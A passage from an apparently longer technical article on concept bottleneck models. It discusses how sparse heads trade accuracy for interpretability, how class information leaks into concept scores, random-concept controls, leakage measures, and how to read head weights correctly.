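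At an NCC of 5, ImageNet accuracy was 72.2% with the GPT-4.1 concepts and 56.8% with the open model's concepts. At the higher levels, the averages were 73.9% and 71.2%, respectively. A head with 20 or 30 concepts can combine many vague scores into a usable signal, but a head with five needs each score to separate classes well. On CUB, switching to the open model's concepts lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points at an NCC of 5. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the smaller datasets may depend more on leakage, which would hide some of the loss.

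Generic concepts probably also contribute to DN-CBM's steep curve, but its CLIP backbone differs from the other models' backbones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of the backbone.

#### Whether the backbone was trained on the same classes

Oikarinen et al. and Du et al. both fitted sparse heads to backbone features, without a concept layer, with about 30 nonzero weights per class. For CUB and ImageNet, Oikarinen et al. used networks trained on those classes. Du et al. used a ResNet-50 that was probably CLIP's, judging by its accuracies.

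| Dataset | Trained on the same classes: dense | Sparse | General backbone: dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 71.00% | 53.34% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 73.14% | 57.03% |

A sparse head loses less than 2 points of accuracy when the backbone was trained on the classes being predicted, and 16 to 18 points when the backbone is a general one. Training on the classes gives the network features that separate them, so a few features per class preserve most of the accuracy. In a general backbone, the information about a class is probably spread over many features.

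A concept layer can recover some of the lost accuracy. On ImageNet with the general backbone, the label-free model reached 66.0% at about the same sparsity, nine points more than the sparse head on raw features. Each concept score combines all the backbone's features, so it can gather information spread among them. A larger backbone also reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. With the much stronger ViT-L/14, Du and colleagues measured 84.1% for the dense ImageNet classifier, 73.0% for the sparse head on raw features and 79.7% for the label-free model.

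If the backbone was trained on the same classes, a flat accuracy curve is ambiguous. Five concept scores may be enough because the concepts describe the class well, or because the scores carry information about the class that the backbone learned in training.

#### Whether the features adapt to the sparse head

On ImageNet, a GLM-SAGA head with at most five raw ResNet-50 features per class reaches 58.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the dense layer. Norrenbrock and colleagues raised this to 76.7%, still with five features per class, by using their loss term for diverse features and retraining the layers beneath the frozen head. Restricting the model to 50 features in total reduced accuracy to 72.8%.

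Low accuracy at five features per class therefore doesn't show that the task needs more than five, because the features may not have been trained to work in such small groups. Retraining also puts a CBM's concept names in doubt, but it may not be necessary. M-CBM reaches 71.2% on ImageNet at an NEC of 5 without retraining its backbone. This is 13 points more than the sparse head on raw features, which suggests that better concepts can achieve much of the improvement that retraining does.

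### Accuracy as the vocabulary grows

Stammer and colleagues control the total number of concepts instead of the number per class, adding concepts until the model can replace its black-box teacher. The table lists the final vocabulary and the model's accuracy minus the teacher's. All accuracies here are balanced accuracies.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
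| Imagenette (easy ImageNet classes) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Vehicles and machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 94 | −0.2 |
| PubMed-20k (sentences in medical abstracts) | 5 | 100 | 0.0 |

The skin lesion task has few classes but by far the largest vocabulary. Its images are unlike ordinary photographs, and its teacher is weak. With a sparse autoencoder trained only on general images, the model fell 12.4 points short of the teacher. Adapting the autoencoder to the task reduced the gap to 2.2 points but increased the vocabulary from 358 concepts to 447.

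The type of score also changes the number of concepts needed. When Stammer and colleagues turned the scores into yes/no values, the Imagenette vocabulary grew from 34 to 90 concepts and the flower vocabulary from 166 to 335. A yes/no value carries less information, so the model needs more concepts.

The last two rows are text classifiers built on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. On AG News, the 94 concepts gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier on all 31,477 active units of the autoencoder. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to classify a sentence from a study as background, objective, methods, results or conclusion, 100 concepts gave 76.0% and a linear classifier on 25,893 units gave 73.6%. About half of the PubMed-20k concepts were enough to reach 90% of the final accuracy, while AG News needed two-thirds. So large vocabularies can be unnecessary for text as well as for images.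 But each class can have nonzero weights on any of the 94 or 100 concepts, so these results don't show how accurate a classifier would be with five concepts per class.

The method also stops early if the teacher is poor. When the teacher was a smaller language model that named the topic, the AG News vocabulary shrank to 30 concepts, and accuracy was only 70.5%. A linear classifier on the same model's autoencoder units reached 88.3%, so the vocabulary was small because the teacher was weak, not because the task was easy.

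### What people gain from a sparser head

The human studies support sparsity for some purposes but not others. In the crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues, workers compared the top five concept names from two models at a time. The study used 350 random ImageNet images that four models all classified correctly. Three workers judged each pair, for a total of 3,150 comparisons.

The workers preferred the sparse label-free model to an ordinary dense network with automatically named features in 64% of comparisons, and to the same network with a sparse last layer in 65%. These figures rose to 74% and 79% after the researchers removed workers who gave inconsistent answers. But sparsity made little difference when the workers compared the model with the dense version of the same bottleneck. They evidently cared about which concepts appeared, since they gave relevance to the image as a reason in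 about 80% of cases and informativeness in about 30%.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar study with 200 images and three workers per comparison. Workers compared explanations from VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5 with those from the label-free model on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means both are equally reasonable and higher ratings favor VLG-CBM. The average rating was 3.33. This is a small preference, and sparsity may not be the reason, because the two models also had different concepts and concept scores.

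Wong and colleagues tested whether people can predict what the model will do, which is more relevant to reading weights. Their annotators predicted its behavior far better with a sparse layer than with a dense one, where they did only slightly better than chance. Together, the studies suggest that sparsity helps people understand how the model behaves but does not make an explanation look more reasonable.

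None of the three studies compared five concepts with 10 or 30 in the same model. The usual argument for five is Miller's estimate, which is a reason to keep lists short but doesn't justify giving up many points of accuracy to cut a list from eight concepts to five.

### Choosing a level from a validation curve

A builder can choose the level of sparsity as follows:

1. Set aside validation images for choosing the head and test images for the final result. Neither the head nor, if possible, the backbone should have trained on them.
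2. Fit the regularization path. For each head, record NEC, NCC, the number of concepts in use and validation accuracy, and use balanced accuracy if the classes are very unequal. Measure the dense head and the original network too.
3. Estimate the uncertainty of the best accuracy. For accuracy p on n images, the standard error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.
4. Take the sparsest head whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best, or within a larger loss that the builder has decided to accept in advance.
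5. Check the accuracy of each class at that level, because the average can hide a class that has lost most of its concepts.
6. Measure the chosen head once on the test images, and report the result with the backbone, the vocabulary size and the sparsity measure.

De Santis and colleagues take their CUB and ImageNet validation images from the training sets. This is common practice, but the pretrained backbones may already have learned from those images and their labels. Accuracy can then be higher on the validation images than on new ones, and the accuracy-sparsity curve can look flatter than it is.

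Suppose a bird classifier has 600 validation images and gives this curve:

| NEC | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 74.0% | 73.7% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 58.0% |

The standard error at 74% is 1.8 points, so the limit is 72.2% and the rule selects 15 concepts per class. Using ten would lose an estimated 2.5 points of accuracy. Using five would lose 16 points, and with a loss that large, it makes more sense to improve the concepts than to tighten the penalty further.

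Small validation sets make the choice unreliable. ISIC2018 has 193 validation images, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points. When Stammer and colleagues loosened their stopping rule on this dataset, the gap to the teacher grew from 3.1 to 8.8 points on the validation images but only from 2.2 to 2.5 on the test images. Someone relying on the validation figures would have rejected the smaller vocabulary, even though it did almost as well on the test images.

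Comparing two heads on the same images is more precise than comparing their separate standard errors, because on most images both heads are right or both are wrong. Suppose the larger head is right on 20 of the 600 bird images that the smaller one gets wrong, and the smaller head is right on 12 that the larger one gets wrong. The difference is 8 images, or 1.3 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{20+12}/600$, or 0.9 points. The larger head is probably a little better, but the data are compatible with no difference, so the smaller head is a reasonable choice.

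## Testing whether the scores carry more than their names say

A validation curve shows how much accuracy a sparse head keeps, but not where that accuracy comes from. Some of it may come from leakage, which is class information in the concept scores beyond what the concept names describe. The fitted head will use this information if that lowers the loss.

### How class information gets into a score

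*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) describes a classifier that separates cats from dogs using only two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so correct yes/no answers would not distinguish them. But the scores are probabilities, so the classifier can still separate them if the concept layer scores "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs.

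Suppose every cat gets 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, every dog gets the reverse, and the two animals are equally common. Each score then has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so standardizing turns its two values into 1 and −1. If the weights for "cat" are 1 on fur and −1 on tail, every cat gets a class score of 2 and every dog gets −2. If the weights for "dog" are all zero, the softmax classifies every image correctly with 88% confidence.

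The weight of 1 on "fur" is correct, but the name is wrong. A reader would conclude that the model recognizes cats by their fur, when it relies on a code for the class contained in the "fur" score. If a user corrects a dog's "fur" score from 0.93 to 1 because the dog has fur, the standardized score jumps from −1 to 6 and the model predicts "cat".

A concept layer can learn such a code when it trains together with the head, because the code reduces classification errors. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs when the concept layer trains first and never receives the class labels. They took images of handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only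 these two scores. Neither concept was true of any image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but the second network reached 69%.

The probability of being a four depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and this distance differs between, say, a one and an eight. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

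Mahinpei and colleagues then used meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a random plane an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes/no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
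| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly on the pixels reached 99% accuracy. Restricting scores to yes/no values limits how much information they can carry, but 100 meaningless yes/no values still gave 78%. On an artificial dataset with three concepts, the true concept labels allowed 74.5% accuracy, predicted probabilities 89.5% and unbounded scores 95.9%. Most sparse heads use standardized logits or similarities, which are unbounded and so leave the most room for extra information.

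Leakage is more likely when concepts are missing. In another test, the class depended on three independent yes/no concepts, but the bottleneck had only two of them. When the bottleneck and head were trained jointly, the model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of the same two concepts. Each of the two scores also carried some information about the missing concept. Across these experiments, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the fitted model gave one concept more importance than it had in the rule that generated the data.

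### Why a dense head can work with random concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear heads. They replaced the trained concept layer with a random one, drawing every entry of $W_c$ from a standard normal distribution. Their theorem bounds how well a linear head on the $k$ random scores, one per concept, can copy a linear classifier $v^\top h + b$ that uses the backbone's $d$ features $h$ directly.

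A head with weights $u$ on the scores $W_c h$ computes $u^\top W_c h$, which is the same as putting the weights $W_c^\top u$ on the features. With the best choice of bias, the average squared difference between the two classifiers is

$$(v - W_c^\top u)^\top \Sigma\, (v - W_c^\top u) \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)\, \lVert v - W_c^\top u \rVert_2^2$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)$, is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most, and is unrelated to the penalty λ.

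Varying $u$ makes $W_c^\top u$ run through every combination of the $k$ random directions. The smallest possible distance is therefore the distance from $v$ to the $k$-dimensional space that these directions span. Such a space favors no direction, so on average it captures a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $v$ and misses the rest. The expected squared error with the best head is then

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert v \rVert_2^2 & k < d \\[2mm] 0 & k \ge d \end{cases}$$

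Once $k$ reaches $d$, the random directions span the whole feature space, and the head can reproduce any linear classifier exactly. Standardizing the scores doesn't change this, because it only shifts and rescales them.

The table applies the bound to the five label-free bottlenecks of Oikarinen and colleagues, as if their concept layers were random.

| Dataset | Features (d) | Concepts (k) | 1 − k/d |
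|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 128 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 824 | 0.20 |
| CUB | 512 | 211 | 0.59 |
| Places365 | 2,048 | 2,202 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 2,048 | 4,505 | 0 |

The Places365 and ImageNet models have so many concepts that a dense head would lose no accuracy even if every concept direction were random. High accuracy from a dense head of that size is therefore not evidence that the concept names are right.

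The bound is often pessimistic for smaller vocabularies. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, so fewer than $d$ scores can capture most of the variation. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which dense heads preserved the original accuracy with about half as many concepts as features.

A sparse classifier usually can't copy $v$ from random directions, because that takes nearly all of them. Five directions picked at random from a 512-dimensional space capture on average about 1% of $v$'s squared length. A solver that picks the best five out of hundreds captures more, but still only a small part.

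### Do linear models ignore their concepts?

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same algebra. A linear concept layer followed by a linear head computes $W_F W_c h$, and $W_F W_c$ is a single matrix. They argue that the model is therefore just a linear classifier on the backbone's features and bypasses the concept layer entirely, which they call the linearity problem.

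In their demonstration on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear bottlenecks exceeded 85% accuracy whether the concepts were random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". A linear classifier on the raw ResNet-50 features reached 91.3%. Even a meaningless string is more similar to some images than to others, so a concept layer can learn to predict that similarity.

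Two linear layers are always equivalent to one matrix, but the concepts still limit which matrix it can be. When $k$ is smaller than $d$, each row of the product must be a linear combination of the $k$ concept directions. The CUB bottleneck with 211 concepts can use at most 211 of the 512 dimensions, and the concept list determines which ones. The failure of the ConceptNet vocabulary on CUB showed that this choice can matter a great deal. The random-string experiment used 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50, so it was close to the case in which the concept list matters least.

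The concept directions must also span the feature space, which $k \ge d$ alone does not guarantee. If an image-text model uses 512-number vectors, its similarities for any number of phrases are all combinations of the same 512 numbers, so a linear layer fitted to those similarities by least squares spans at most 512 dimensions.

With a penalty, the choice of concepts also affects the fitted classifier, because the penalty acts on W_F and not on the product. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have a variance of 1, and a classifier adds them. If each concept measures one feature, the head needs weights of 1 and 1. If one concept measures the first feature and the other measures the first plus a tenth of the second, the same classifier needs weights of −9 and 10. The L1 penalty is then more than nine times as large, so the solver would return a different classifier. The claim that the choice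 of concepts doesn't affect a linear model therefore holds fully only when the concepts span all $d$ dimensions and no penalty acts on the head.

The collapse also doesn't show that any score has the wrong name. If $W_c$ detects yellow accurately, the weight on "a yellow color" still correctly describes how the model uses yellow, even though $W_F W_c$ is a single matrix. But the collapse does mean that the model's accuracy isn't evidence that its concepts are meaningful, since a model with meaningless concepts could have been as accurate.

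### What an untrained concept layer achieves

Srivastava and colleagues used the theorem's random layer as a control. They left W_c at its random starting values, fitted sparse heads on top, and compared the resulting models with trained ones at the same NEC. The averages again cover NEC levels from 5 to 30.

| Dataset | Backbone | Untrained, NEC = 5 | Untrained, average | Label-free, NEC = 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC = 5 |
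|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.55% | 77.45% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 29.52% | 47.21% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet | CLIP ResNet-50 | 18.04% | 39.63% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 61.97% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB | CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.37% | 40.13% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91% | 73.44% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

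With CLIP as the backbone, a budget of five concepts per class removes much of the untrained layer's accuracy, as Srivastava and colleagues intended. On ImageNet, that layer's accuracy falls to 18%, about 35 points below the label-free model's. But 18% is still 180 times the accuracy of guessing among 1,000 classes, so some of the label-free model's accuracy probably doesn't depend on what its concepts mean either.

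The last row is the exception. With a backbone trained on the same bird species, five random scores per class reach 68.9%, 15 points more than five label-free concepts and only 7 points less than VLG-CBM. This backbone's features already separate the species, so almost any direction probably distinguishes some species from others. The same effect appears to a lesser degree on ImageNet, where the untrained layer does much better with the backbone trained on ImageNet's classes.

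Part of the gap on CUB may come from the size of the vocabulary. The untrained layer had 512 scores, while label-free models for CUB have a little over 200. Bird descriptions also repeat the same colors and body parts, so their scores may be less varied than random ones. The result shows that 53.5%, or even 70%, on this backbone is no evidence that the label-free concepts are right, though it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

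### Random words and class-conditioned annotation

Using an untrained layer tests the backbone and the head but skips the step that produces concept labels. De Santis and colleagues tested that step by running VLG-CBM's full pipeline with every concept name replaced by a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza". On CUB, the model came close to the original network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5 with either real or random names, so one or two nonsense concepts were enough to identify a species.

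The leak occurs because VLG-CBM searches each image only for the concepts assigned to its class. If "bird pizza" is assigned only to the cardinal class, VLG-CBM never checks for it in a photograph of a blue jay, so every image labeled positive shows a cardinal. A concept layer trained on these labels learns to detect cardinals under the name "bird pizza". It learns this class information during training, so it can use it at test time without being given a class label.

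For this to happen, the detector has to mark bird pizza as present in at least some photographs. Detectors of this kind readily make such mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues compared theirs with the human labels in CUB and found that about 28% of its positive marks were wrong, averaged over the concepts, even though the attributes were real.

The same thing can happen to a concept with a sensible name. If only the cardinal's list contains "a black mask on the face", the score may end up detecting cardinals rather than black masks, although other species have black masks too. Its weight for "cardinal" will then be large, and the explanation will look excellent.

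De Santis and colleagues removed the problem by searching every image for every concept. Accuracy dropped with both real and random names, and it again depended on sparsity. At low NCC, real names gave only slightly higher accuracy than random ones, so correct names were again unnecessary for much of this model's remaining accuracy. Their own M-CBM, which also labels concepts without regard to class, was clearly more accurate with real names than with random ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the difference nearly disappeared from an NCC of 10 upward.

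### How far the remedies go

Sparsity is the easiest remedy, and the controls support it as long as the head is very sparse and the backbone has not already separated the classes. The usual 25 to 35 concepts per class are too many for it to work reliably. De Santis and colleagues note that models with random words stay well above chance even at low NCC.

Class-agnostic annotation removes one severe leak, and the main reason not to use it is cost. M-CBM keeps the cost down by annotating only a sample of images for each concept, chosen from a mix of classes.

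Tapli and colleagues propose a nonlinear concept layer that passes the features through a linear map, a ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), and a second linear map that produces the scores. They trained it to match the similarities from an image-text model. When they replaced the real concepts with random strings, its accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by roughly 25 points, while the linear version's accuracy hardly changed. Results with random strings also varied more from run to run.

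This makes accuracy more informative about the concept list, but it does not force predictions to depend only on the concepts' meanings. The class scores are $W_F V \max(0, U h)$, where $U$ and $V$ are the two linear maps. $W_F$ and $V$ still combine into one matrix, which acts on the hidden units instead of the backbone's features. The random strings probably did worse because the hidden units were trained to predict meaningless similarities and discarded useful information. The comparison also used 4,751 real concepts but only 2,500 strings, which may explain part of the drop. Mahinpei and colleagues used networks with two hidden ReLU layers to score "is a 4" and "is a 5", and those scores still leaked.

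The ReLU also lowers accuracy. In an ablation on ImageNet100, the linear model reached 88.0% and the nonlinear one 82.3%. Training the head to imitate a linear classifier on the raw features raised the nonlinear model to 85.6%. That extra training rewards the head for using any class information in the scores, whether or not that information matches the scores' names. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that these models still need checking for leakage.

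Builders with human concept labels have stronger options. Havasi and colleagues pass only yes/no values to the head. They add a side channel of a few unnamed yes/no variables, so that information missing from the named concepts can pass through it instead of through the concept scores. They also predict the concepts one after another, each depending on those before it, so that the model can learn that fur and scales exclude each other.

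Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, change the training objective instead. They point out that ordinary training requires a score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. They add a term that also makes the score predictable from the concept's label. For a yes/no concept, the term pulls every score toward 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so that small differences in score between images can no longer encode the class.

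### Measuring leakage

Two proposals from 2025 measure leakage with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Uncertainty itself is the entropy $H$. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare each predicted score $\hat c_i$ with the true concept label $c_i$. Their concepts-task leakage is

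$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $y$ is the class. Suppose there are four equally common classes, and a concept is present in exactly two of them. The true label then provides one of the two bits needed to identify the class. If the score identifies the class completely, it provides both bits, and CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts, to show whether the score for one contains too much information about another.

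These measures detect problems that concept accuracy misses. On an artificial dataset of 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When they replaced the predicted scores with the true concept values, one model was still as accurate as a head trained on the true values, but the other was 67 points less accurate. The leakage measures were higher for the second model. Across six datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

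They also found more leakage when concepts were missing and when a linear head had to learn a nonlinear rule. Both findings come from models whose concept layer and head were trained together. In a label-free pipeline, the concept layer is already fixed when the head is fitted, so a poor fit cannot change the scores, but the solver can still use any information they contain.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the scores together and measure

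$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

The scores may carry information about the class beyond what the true concepts provide. To estimate how much, one trains a classifier on the true concept labels and another on the labels plus the scores. The estimate is the first classifier's cross-entropy on test images minus the second's. If the losses are 0.9 and 0.6, the estimate is 0.3. In experiments mainly on synthetic data, boosted decision trees gave the most reliable estimates. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

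The joint measure can detect codes that CTL misses. For example, if image quality raises and lowers the "fur" and "tail" scores together, neither score alone reveals much about the class, but the difference between them still does.

Both methods need true concept labels, and a label-free bottleneck has none. Labels from CLIP or a language model are a doubtful substitute, because they may contain the same errors as the scores. A builder could have people label a few important concepts on several hundred images and compute CTL for those concepts.

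Tapli and colleagues offer a check that needs no labels. For each image, they take the 100 highest standardized similarities, turn them into probabilities with a softmax, and compute the entropy. Lower values mean that a few concepts stand out. With the image-text model SAIL, the average on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for real concepts and 4.50 for Roman-law terms, out of a maximum of 4.61. With CLIP, both averages were 4.48, and on CUB the Roman-law terms scored slightly better than the human-chosen bird attributes. The check is therefore of little use for CLIP-based bottlenecks. It also measures how well a vocabulary suits the images, not leakage itself.

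### Is leakage always harmful?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that not all leakage is harmful. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to give up accuracy. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information stays separate from the model's representation of each concept, so that correcting a concept still works.

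The main example is a CUB model with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. Its training includes an extra loss term that rewards correct predictions when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each class in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, almost as many as between two training runs of the restricted model (4.45). Without the extra loss term, only 2.01 matched.

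This is good evidence that leakage does not have to distort the weights on named concepts. But the favorable result depends on human concept labels and on unnamed units that can absorb the extra information. In an ordinary label-free bottleneck, every score has a name, so any leaked information is carried by a named score. The matching top-five lists are also weak evidence of completeness, because the additional 26 points of accuracy have to come largely from the unnamed units, which a chart of the top five weights would mostly leave out. The example supports describing leakage by the use of the model it affects, such as correcting scores or reading weights, instead of declaring the whole model uninterpretable.

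### Running a random-concept control

A random-concept control needs no concept labels and can reuse most of an existing pipeline:

1. Build an untrained control by drawing W_c from a normal distribution. This shows how much accuracy the backbone and the head can produce without any concept training.
2. Build a random-word control by sending meaningless phrases through the complete pipeline, including annotation. If an annotator would reject every phrase, add a word from the domain, as De Santis and colleagues did with "bird". Leave out example images of the original concepts, since these would give the annotator real information.
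3. Match the real model in everything else: the number of concepts, the backbone, the standardization, the solver, and any assignment of concepts to classes. Filters for presence or poor fit may delete most random phrases, so switch them off for the control or add phrases until the number matches.
4. Repeat each control with several random draws, and compare it with the real model at the same NEC or NCC, from about 5 up to a dense head.
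5. Report the accuracy of both models and of guessing, along with the difference between real and random concepts at the sparsity the final model will use.

The two controls can disagree. On CUB with the bird-trained backbone, VLG-CBM beats the untrained layer by 7 points at an NEC of 5. But it does about as well with nonsense names as with real ones, so the random-word control reveals a leak from its class-conditioned labels that the untrained control misses.

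If random concepts classify as accurately as the real ones, accuracy is no evidence that the names are right. The names may still be right, but showing this requires checking the scores themselves. If the real concepts do much better, their scores contain class information that the random ones lack at that sparsity. This doesn't show that each name is correct, since a score called "webbed feet" that responds to water would also beat a random string at recognizing ducks.

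The comparison also applies only at the sparsity the builder tested. M-CBM's real concepts beat random words at an NCC of 5 but not clearly at 10, so a good result at 5 doesn't justify reading the weights of a head that uses 30 concepts per class.

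## Reading one weight correctly

A weight has meaning only relative to the training images, the other classes and the other concepts in the model, so a reader can misread it even when the concept scores are accurate and uncorrelated.

### The exact meaning

A weight of 0.8 on "a yellow color" for "lemon" means that the lemon score rises by 0.8 when the yellow score rises by one standard deviation and all other concept scores stay the same. This weight alone doesn't determine how much the probability of "lemon" changes, or even whether it rises, because the scores of other classes may depend on yellow too.

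A weight describes a concept's effect with the other scores held fixed, so it applies only to the concept list used in the fit. Refitting the head with a different list can change a concept's weight even if the concept is independent of everything added or removed. *Making apples from oranges* explains why with a medical example. A randomized treatment X is either 0 or 1, an independent variable C is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the log-odds of the outcome are log(10)·X + C. At any fixed value of C, treatment multiplies the odds by 10, so its coefficient is log(10), or about 2.3. If the model leaves out C, the outcome has a probability of 50% without treatment and about 61.5% with it. The odds ratio is then only about 1.6 and the coefficient about 0.47, although the treatment has not changed. Statisticians call such coefficients noncollapsible.

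If a concept has a weight of 0.8 in one head and 0.5 in another that was fitted with a different concept list or budget, those weights alone don't show that the first model's class depends more on that concept.

### Converting to raw units

To express a weight per unit of the original score, divide it by the concept's standard deviation, as Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, do for their coefficients. The bias has to change as well. With $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for the mean and standard deviation of concept $k$ over the training images,

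$$w_{ck}^{\text{raw}} = \frac{w_{ck}}{\sigma_k}, \qquad b_c^{\text{raw}} = b_c - \sum_k \frac{w_{ck}\,\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose the CLIP similarities for "a yellow color" have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.04. A standardized weight of 0.8 then equals a raw weight of 0.8 / 0.04 = 20, so a rise of 0.01 in similarity adds 0.2 to the lemon score. Converting this weight to raw units also lowers the bias by 20 × 0.20 = 4.

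For an image with a similarity of 0.24, the contribution is 0.8 with standardized scores and 4.8 with raw scores. Both models make the same prediction because the raw bias is 4 lower. A contribution's size depends on the baseline, which is an average image for standardized scores and a score of zero for raw ones. The average image is usually the more useful baseline, since a CLIP similarity of exactly zero has no special meaning.

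Raw units help when the unit means something, as with a probability or a yes/no value. The training objective of the label-free concept layer leaves the scale of each raw score arbitrary, so raw units don't help there.

### What "NOT concept" means

Charts of CBM weights often put "NOT" before a concept's name, and the word has two different meanings. In the diagrams that Oikarinen and colleagues draw for whole classes, it marks a negative weight. In their charts for single images, it marks a negative score. De Santis and colleagues still used both conventions in 2026. The same concept can therefore carry the label in one chart and not in the other:

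| Weight | Score | Effect on the class score | Class diagram | Image chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above average | raises it | concept | concept |
| positive | below average | lowers it | concept | NOT concept |
| negative | above average | lowers it | NOT concept | concept |
| negative | below average | raises it | NOT concept | NOT concept |

Neither kind of "NOT" shows that the concept is absent. A negative standardized score means only that the concept scored below its training average, not that it does not appear in the image, as Srivastava and colleagues write. If a concept has an average probability of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an image with a probability of 0.7 gets a standardized score of −0.5. The chart then prints "NOT", although by the model's estimate the concept is more likely present than absent.

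This affects how to read their count of such entries among the top five contributions on CUB, which was 6,687 of 28,950 (23.1%) for the label-free model and 162 (0.56%) for VLG-CBM. The entries counted are below-average scores, and some of those features may have been visible in the photographs. The difference is still real, and explanations built on what an image lacks are probably less helpful to most readers.

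The absence of a rare concept also contributes little. A yes/no concept that is present in 1% of images has a standardized score of about −0.1 when it is absent, so even a weight of −1 adds only 0.1 to the class score. Large "NOT" contributions have to come from common concepts or from scores that sometimes fall far below their average.

A concept can have a negative weight for a class even if members of the class have it to some degree. For example, a classifier that has to separate ponies from horses might give "long legs" a negative weight for "pony", because horses score higher on it.

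### Weights and contributions

A concept's contribution to a class is its weight, which is the same for every image, multiplied by its score on one image. Srivastava and colleagues show a photograph of a bobolink, an American songbird, for which "black v on the back" contributes 4.30 to the correct class, "black and white striped head" 1.94 and "small round body" 0.07. The last figure could come from a weight of 0.7 and a score of 0.1, or from a weight of 0.1 and a score of 0.7. In the first case, body shape could contribute much more on a photograph where it scores higher.

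The distinction also matters for correcting mistakes. De Santis and colleagues describe a skin lesion that their model misclassified as basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score alone to zero, the training average, corrected the diagnosis. The contribution was wrong because the score was wrong, and the weight may have been reasonable. Lowering the weight instead would have changed the model's behavior on every other lesion.

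Ranking a class's concepts by weight can give a different order from ranking them by their average contribution on the class's images. A concept with a weight of 0.5 and an average score of 4 on those images contributes 2.0 on average, while one with a weight of 0.8 and an average score of 0.5 contributes 0.4. A class summary should therefore give each concept's average contribution beside its weight.

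### Comparing classes

Adding the same number to a concept's weight in every class changes all the class scores for any image by the same amount. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the probabilities do too. Many weight tables therefore describe the same classifier.

Suppose a head has three classes, and "citrus fruit" has weights of 2 for "orange", 2 for "lemon" and 0 for "banana". This is how most people would expect the table to look. Subtracting 2 from all three weights gives 0, 0 and −2, with identical predictions. The penalty is not indifferent between them:

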